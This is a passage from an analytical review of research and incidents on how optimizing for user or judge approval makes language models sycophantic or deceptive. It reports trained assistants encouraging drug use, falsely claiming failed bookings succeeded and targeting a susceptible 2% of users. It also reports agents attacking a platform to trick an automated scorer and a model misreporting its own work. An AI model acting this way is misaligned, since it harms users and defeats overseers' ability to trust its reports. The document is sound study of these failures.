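The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training. The original version of the model also simulated the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in one task, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. In each round, the researchers used the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which works with single ratings instead of comparisons. KTO has no separate KL penalty on the reward, but its loss compares the policy with a reference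 model, and a coefficient, here 0.1, controls the strength of that comparison.

In one of the four kinds of conversation, users wanted support for a damaging habit, such as gambling or drug use, and the trained assistant encouraged them. In another, users were considering a risky action, and the assistant left out the dangers. In a third, it agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

The fourth resembles the example of hidden error messages. The user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. The trained assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of booking, or carried on as if nothing had happened.

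Williams and colleagues measured harm by using GPT-4o-mini as a judge or by recording whether the simulated user took the harmful action. The base policy had behaved well, apart from some cases of risky advice and a tendency to agree with users on politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, so by these measures true utility fell below the base policy's level.

#### Why 2% of users can be enough

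Williams and colleagues then changed the conversations about damaging habits so that only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage them and to give the others appropriate advice. Descriptions of the users' characters helped the assistant tell the two groups apart, but the effect remained when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

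The majority's ratings don't protect a susceptible minority if the policy can tell the two groups apart. Suppose encouragement gains one point with the 2% of users who are susceptible and loses one point with everyone else. If the policy can't tell users apart, encouragement loses 0.96 points on average, so training makes it less likely. If the policy can tell them apart, tilting at λ = 3 multiplies the odds of encouragement by about 20 for susceptible users and divides them by about 20 for the others.

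Averaging the KL divergence over all users would hide most of this change, just as averaging over prompts hides a large change on a few prompts.

Average scores on public benchmarks can also fail to reveal harmful behaviour learned in training. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests often changed little after training, even when every user in training had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users had done so, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. The benchmarks did not include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

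#### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to each round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the conversations about damaging habits, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model was safer.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead. As with the imperfect agreement detector, training reinforced behaviour that earned approval and that the filter missed.

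Asking the trained assistant to reason before it answered almost never stopped the harm. Its reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, though they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

#### How realistic the users were

The experiment shows what a policy can learn from this kind of feedback, but it doesn't measure how often users give it. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action had a good experience with it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since only a small minority of real users would need to give such feedback. Their argument is plausible if the policy can identify these users and training includes enough of their conversations.

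The researchers found the same general pattern with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They expected training on longer conversations, of up to 10 steps, to produce more manipulation, but harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, so the result may be due more to a weak optimizer than to a weak incentive.

### Competing for an audience

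In the previous experiments, a judge rated how well an assistant had served a user. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained models to win over customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages about a real product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between the messages without seeing the source material.

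El and Zou fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message. Neither method had a KL term in its training loss. El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for misleading or harmful content but did not measure overall true utility.

The table shows the results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against the original.

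| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
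| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as a 14% rise in misrepresentation by Llama in the sales task. But there were 1,024 test products, so if the model wrote one pitch for each, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen's social media result is much stronger, with misleading posts rising from about 17 to 49.

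The abstract also combines figures from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with the 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the method with the larger sales gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

Llama's disinformation on social media fell, although the audience and the task were the same as for Qwen, possibly because the covariance depends on the base policy. If Llama's misleading posts were less engaging than its accurate ones, while Qwen's were more engaging, training for the same audience's approval would reduce disinformation in Llama and increase it in Qwen.

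To check the simulated audience's results, El and Zou asked people to compare sales pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama. People preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the result in simulation. The participants did not judge whether the pitches were true.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that training for audience approval can make some kinds of misleading content more common, though the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. It does not establish that true utility fell, because the messages may have improved in other ways.

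### Annotators, users and simulated judges

Williams and colleagues emphasize that paid annotators have an advantage over users because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response. A trick therefore has to work on annotators in general, whereas a user's messages and history can reveal what will work on that person. The advantage disappears when annotators talk to the model and then rate its replies, because their messages can give the same clues.

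Users know better than annotators what they wanted, and they may find out later whether the advice worked, while an annotator usually sees only the conversation. In the shopping study, people's ratings became much more informative once they knew the outcome. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat has the weaknesses of user feedback, and the user doesn't yet know the outcome. A good rating would be harder to win by deception if the user gave it after receiving the product or trying to board the flight.

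Simulated judges let researchers study harmful training without exposing people to it. But most of these results are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers choose what a simulated user can see and, in some experiments, what the user rewards. A single language model that plays every user may also have weaknesses that real people don't have, or lack weaknesses that real people have. The human checks by El and Zou and by Liang and colleagues reduce this concern for sales pitches and shopping advice, but not for the conversations about drugs or violence.

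When one language model gives approval and a similar one measures harm, both may overlook the same failures. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave the users' ratings in one task, filtered training data and judged many of the results. The shopping study avoids much of this problem by calculating utility from the product's specifications and price.

Much of the research on sycophancy also leaves out human judgement. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy, identifies five main definitions, and finds that current studies do not evaluate how people perceive the responses. A benchmark can count how often a model changes its answer, but the count doesn't show whether a user would see the change as flattery, politeness or a reasonable response to new information.

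None of these experiments trained the same model on the same task with annotator, user and simulated feedback. The claim that user feedback is riskier is therefore an inference from what a model can learn about its judge, supported by simulations. A direct comparison would hold the base policy and KL divergence fixed, change only the source of feedback, and measure what happened to people who followed the advice.

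## What deployed systems have shown

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people were using through ChatGPT. It withdrew the updated model within days. OpenAI gave a short account that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which come from users instead of paid annotators. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

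In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the base policy gives a sycophantic reply 20% of the time, and the combined reward scores such replies 0.5 points below balanced ones. At λ = 5, tilting reduces the rate to 2%. Suppose also that each of three changes raises the score of sycophantic replies by 0.2 points. Any one change alone brings the rate to 5%, which a developer could easily miss or accept. All three together put sycophantic replies 0.1 points ahead, and the rate rises to 29%. Adding the three separate increases would have predicted only 12%.

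Before the launch, the new model generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed datasets, but none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

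OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a reply that wins undeserved approval can raise the reward in training and then improve the test results. The expert testers applied a different standard, but OpenAI had only their impressions to weigh against the A/B results.

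The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, partly from user feedback, which had also helped cause the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't explain why feedback after the launch differed from feedback in the trial.

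#### How well the episode fits the theory

Part of this account fits a proxy that is right on average but wrong at its highest scores. OpenAI says the thumbs signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In that case m(u), the mean true utility at each score, would rise through the lower scores, while the highest scores would include replies that users liked because they were agreeable. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That is consistent with this pattern, since users rate advice before they have seen its results.

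An explanation that fits equally well is that the reward favoured agreement at every score on prompts where people want reassurance, so even the first step of optimization did harm. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data on the quality of replies at each score, and OpenAI published no reward distributions. It also did not disclose how it weighted the signals, whether it used a KL penalty, or how far the updated policy had moved from its base. It is also unclear whether the user feedback was new, because the first account describes thumbs ratings as an established part of training.

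The missing measurements also limit the conclusion about harm. OpenAI compared the update with the previous version of GPT-4o, which had already been post-trained. The episode is therefore good evidence that approval and quality diverged between two releases, but it can't show whether true utility fell below the base policy's level.

### What users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar bias in ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs and ones in which the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. All three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

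Some transcripts also contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. In these, users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, but users who had acted or made judgements against their own values gave ratings well below average. This resembles the shopping study, in which people rated bad advice lower once they knew the outcome.

However, part of that contrast results from the classification itself. Signs of a false belief include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", while signs of a distorted action often include regret. Users classed as having false beliefs would therefore tend to be satisfied, and those classed as having taken distorted actions dissatisfied, even if distortion had no effect on ratings.

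Such cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of an actual false belief in 0.048%, or about one in 2,000. They think the true rate is probably higher, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it.

#### Comparing replies to the same prompt

A high rating for a distorting conversation doesn't show that a better reply would have scored lower. Suppose half of all rated conversations are personal and half are technical, and users approve of 80% of the personal ones and 60% of the technical ones, whatever the assistant says. If 8% of the personal conversations and 1% of the technical ones are distorting, users will approve of 78% of distorting conversations, compared with 70% of all conversations, even though distortion has no effect on their approval.

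Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain, which counts against this explanation. But the pattern could also arise within a domain if people who seek validation rate generously. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and there is no record of how the same user would have rated a different reply to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training.

In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues did compare replies to the same prompt. They tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and applied best-of-N with the model. The share of selected replies that took over the user's judgement did not change substantially as N increased.

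This is unusually direct evidence about a reward model from a major developer, and it suggests that the bias in user ratings need not carry over in full. It covers only mild optimization, since best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most about 2.5 nats. The average could also be near zero because the model rewards such replies on some prompts and penalizes them on others. The language model that labelled the replies was inconsistent, which could hide a weak preference.

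### Randomized experiments on advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, randomly assigned people to different replies, which avoided the problem of self-selected ratings. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that endorsed the poster's actions or disapproved of them. In a third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

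The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varied stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

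Participants gave higher ratings to sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to apologize or change their behaviour. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered its ratings but didn't significantly weaken its effect on their judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

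Suppose a reward model learned only the quality difference from the live chats, and the base policy gave sycophantic replies half the time. Tilting at λ = 5 would raise that share to 91%, with a KL divergence of just 0.39 nats, and would lower average willingness to repair by about 0.2 points. A real reward model would also respond to differences among replies of the same kind, and those might favour better advice.

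It is harder to tell whether the participants were worse off. In the imagined disputes, the consensus was that the poster was wrong, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory, so the results don't show that sycophantic advice is worse than no advice.

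Longer studies are scarce. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found lasting benefits for well-being. These results are closer to zero gain than to the loss that negative dependence between reward error and true utility can cause.

### Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could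 trick it, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

In this case, the agents targeted an automated scorer, and there is no sign that misled human raters played a part. The agents did this during an evaluation, whereas the covariance condition concerns which responses training makes more common. Earlier training could have rewarded similar behaviour, but the investigators had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the incident.

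Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse on two unnamed safety evaluations.

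A rater who trusted a false report of completed work could approve it, much like the hidden error message in the earlier example. But OpenAI's testers caught the inaccurate reports, and none of this coverage shows that raters had rewarded them in training, so the case doesn't show that raters were misled or that a scorer was attacked. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. Rewarding completion too strongly could have produced some of the same behaviour without misleading anyone.

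The late-September coverage doesn't identify what caused the deceptive behaviour. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This will help only if the new reward can distinguish accurate reports from inaccurate ones.

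### Inferring dependence from a finished model

For some models, an outsider can work backwards from the result of training. If a policy is the exact optimum for a reward U, rearranging the tilting formula gives

log[π(y)/π₀(y)] = λU(y) − log Z.

For a given prompt, log Z is the same for every response, so anyone who can calculate a response's probability under both the trained and base policies can recover the reward from their ratio, up to scale and a constant. With independent judgements of quality, they can then estimate whether the reward and true utility had a positive or negative covariance on that prompt. This works for open models whose developers also release the base policy. The recovered reward may differ from the one the developers used, because training only approximates the optimum and the ratio also reflects any other training between the two policies, such as supervised fine-tuning.

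Outputs alone are much less informative. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 deployed models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether training made the behaviour more or less common, since training would have increased it from a base rate of 30% but reduced it from a base rate of 70%.

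Comparing releases over time doesn't fully solve this, because users change along with the models. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, potentially distorting ones became more common from around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. They could not attribute the increase to any single cause. It was gradual, and the users who gave ratings may have changed or become more willing to disclose personal problems.

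Outsiders can still test directly whether people rate a harmful reply above a better one in the same situation, as Cheng and colleagues did. Whether that preference affects training depends on the rest of the reward. Before the April update, GPT-4o's primary reward signal had apparently kept sycophancy in check, so user ratings could be biased without much effect on the model. Good behaviour in a deployed model doesn't show that reward error is independent of true utility, because another signal may be cancelling the bias, or the optimization may have been too weak to make the harmful replies common.
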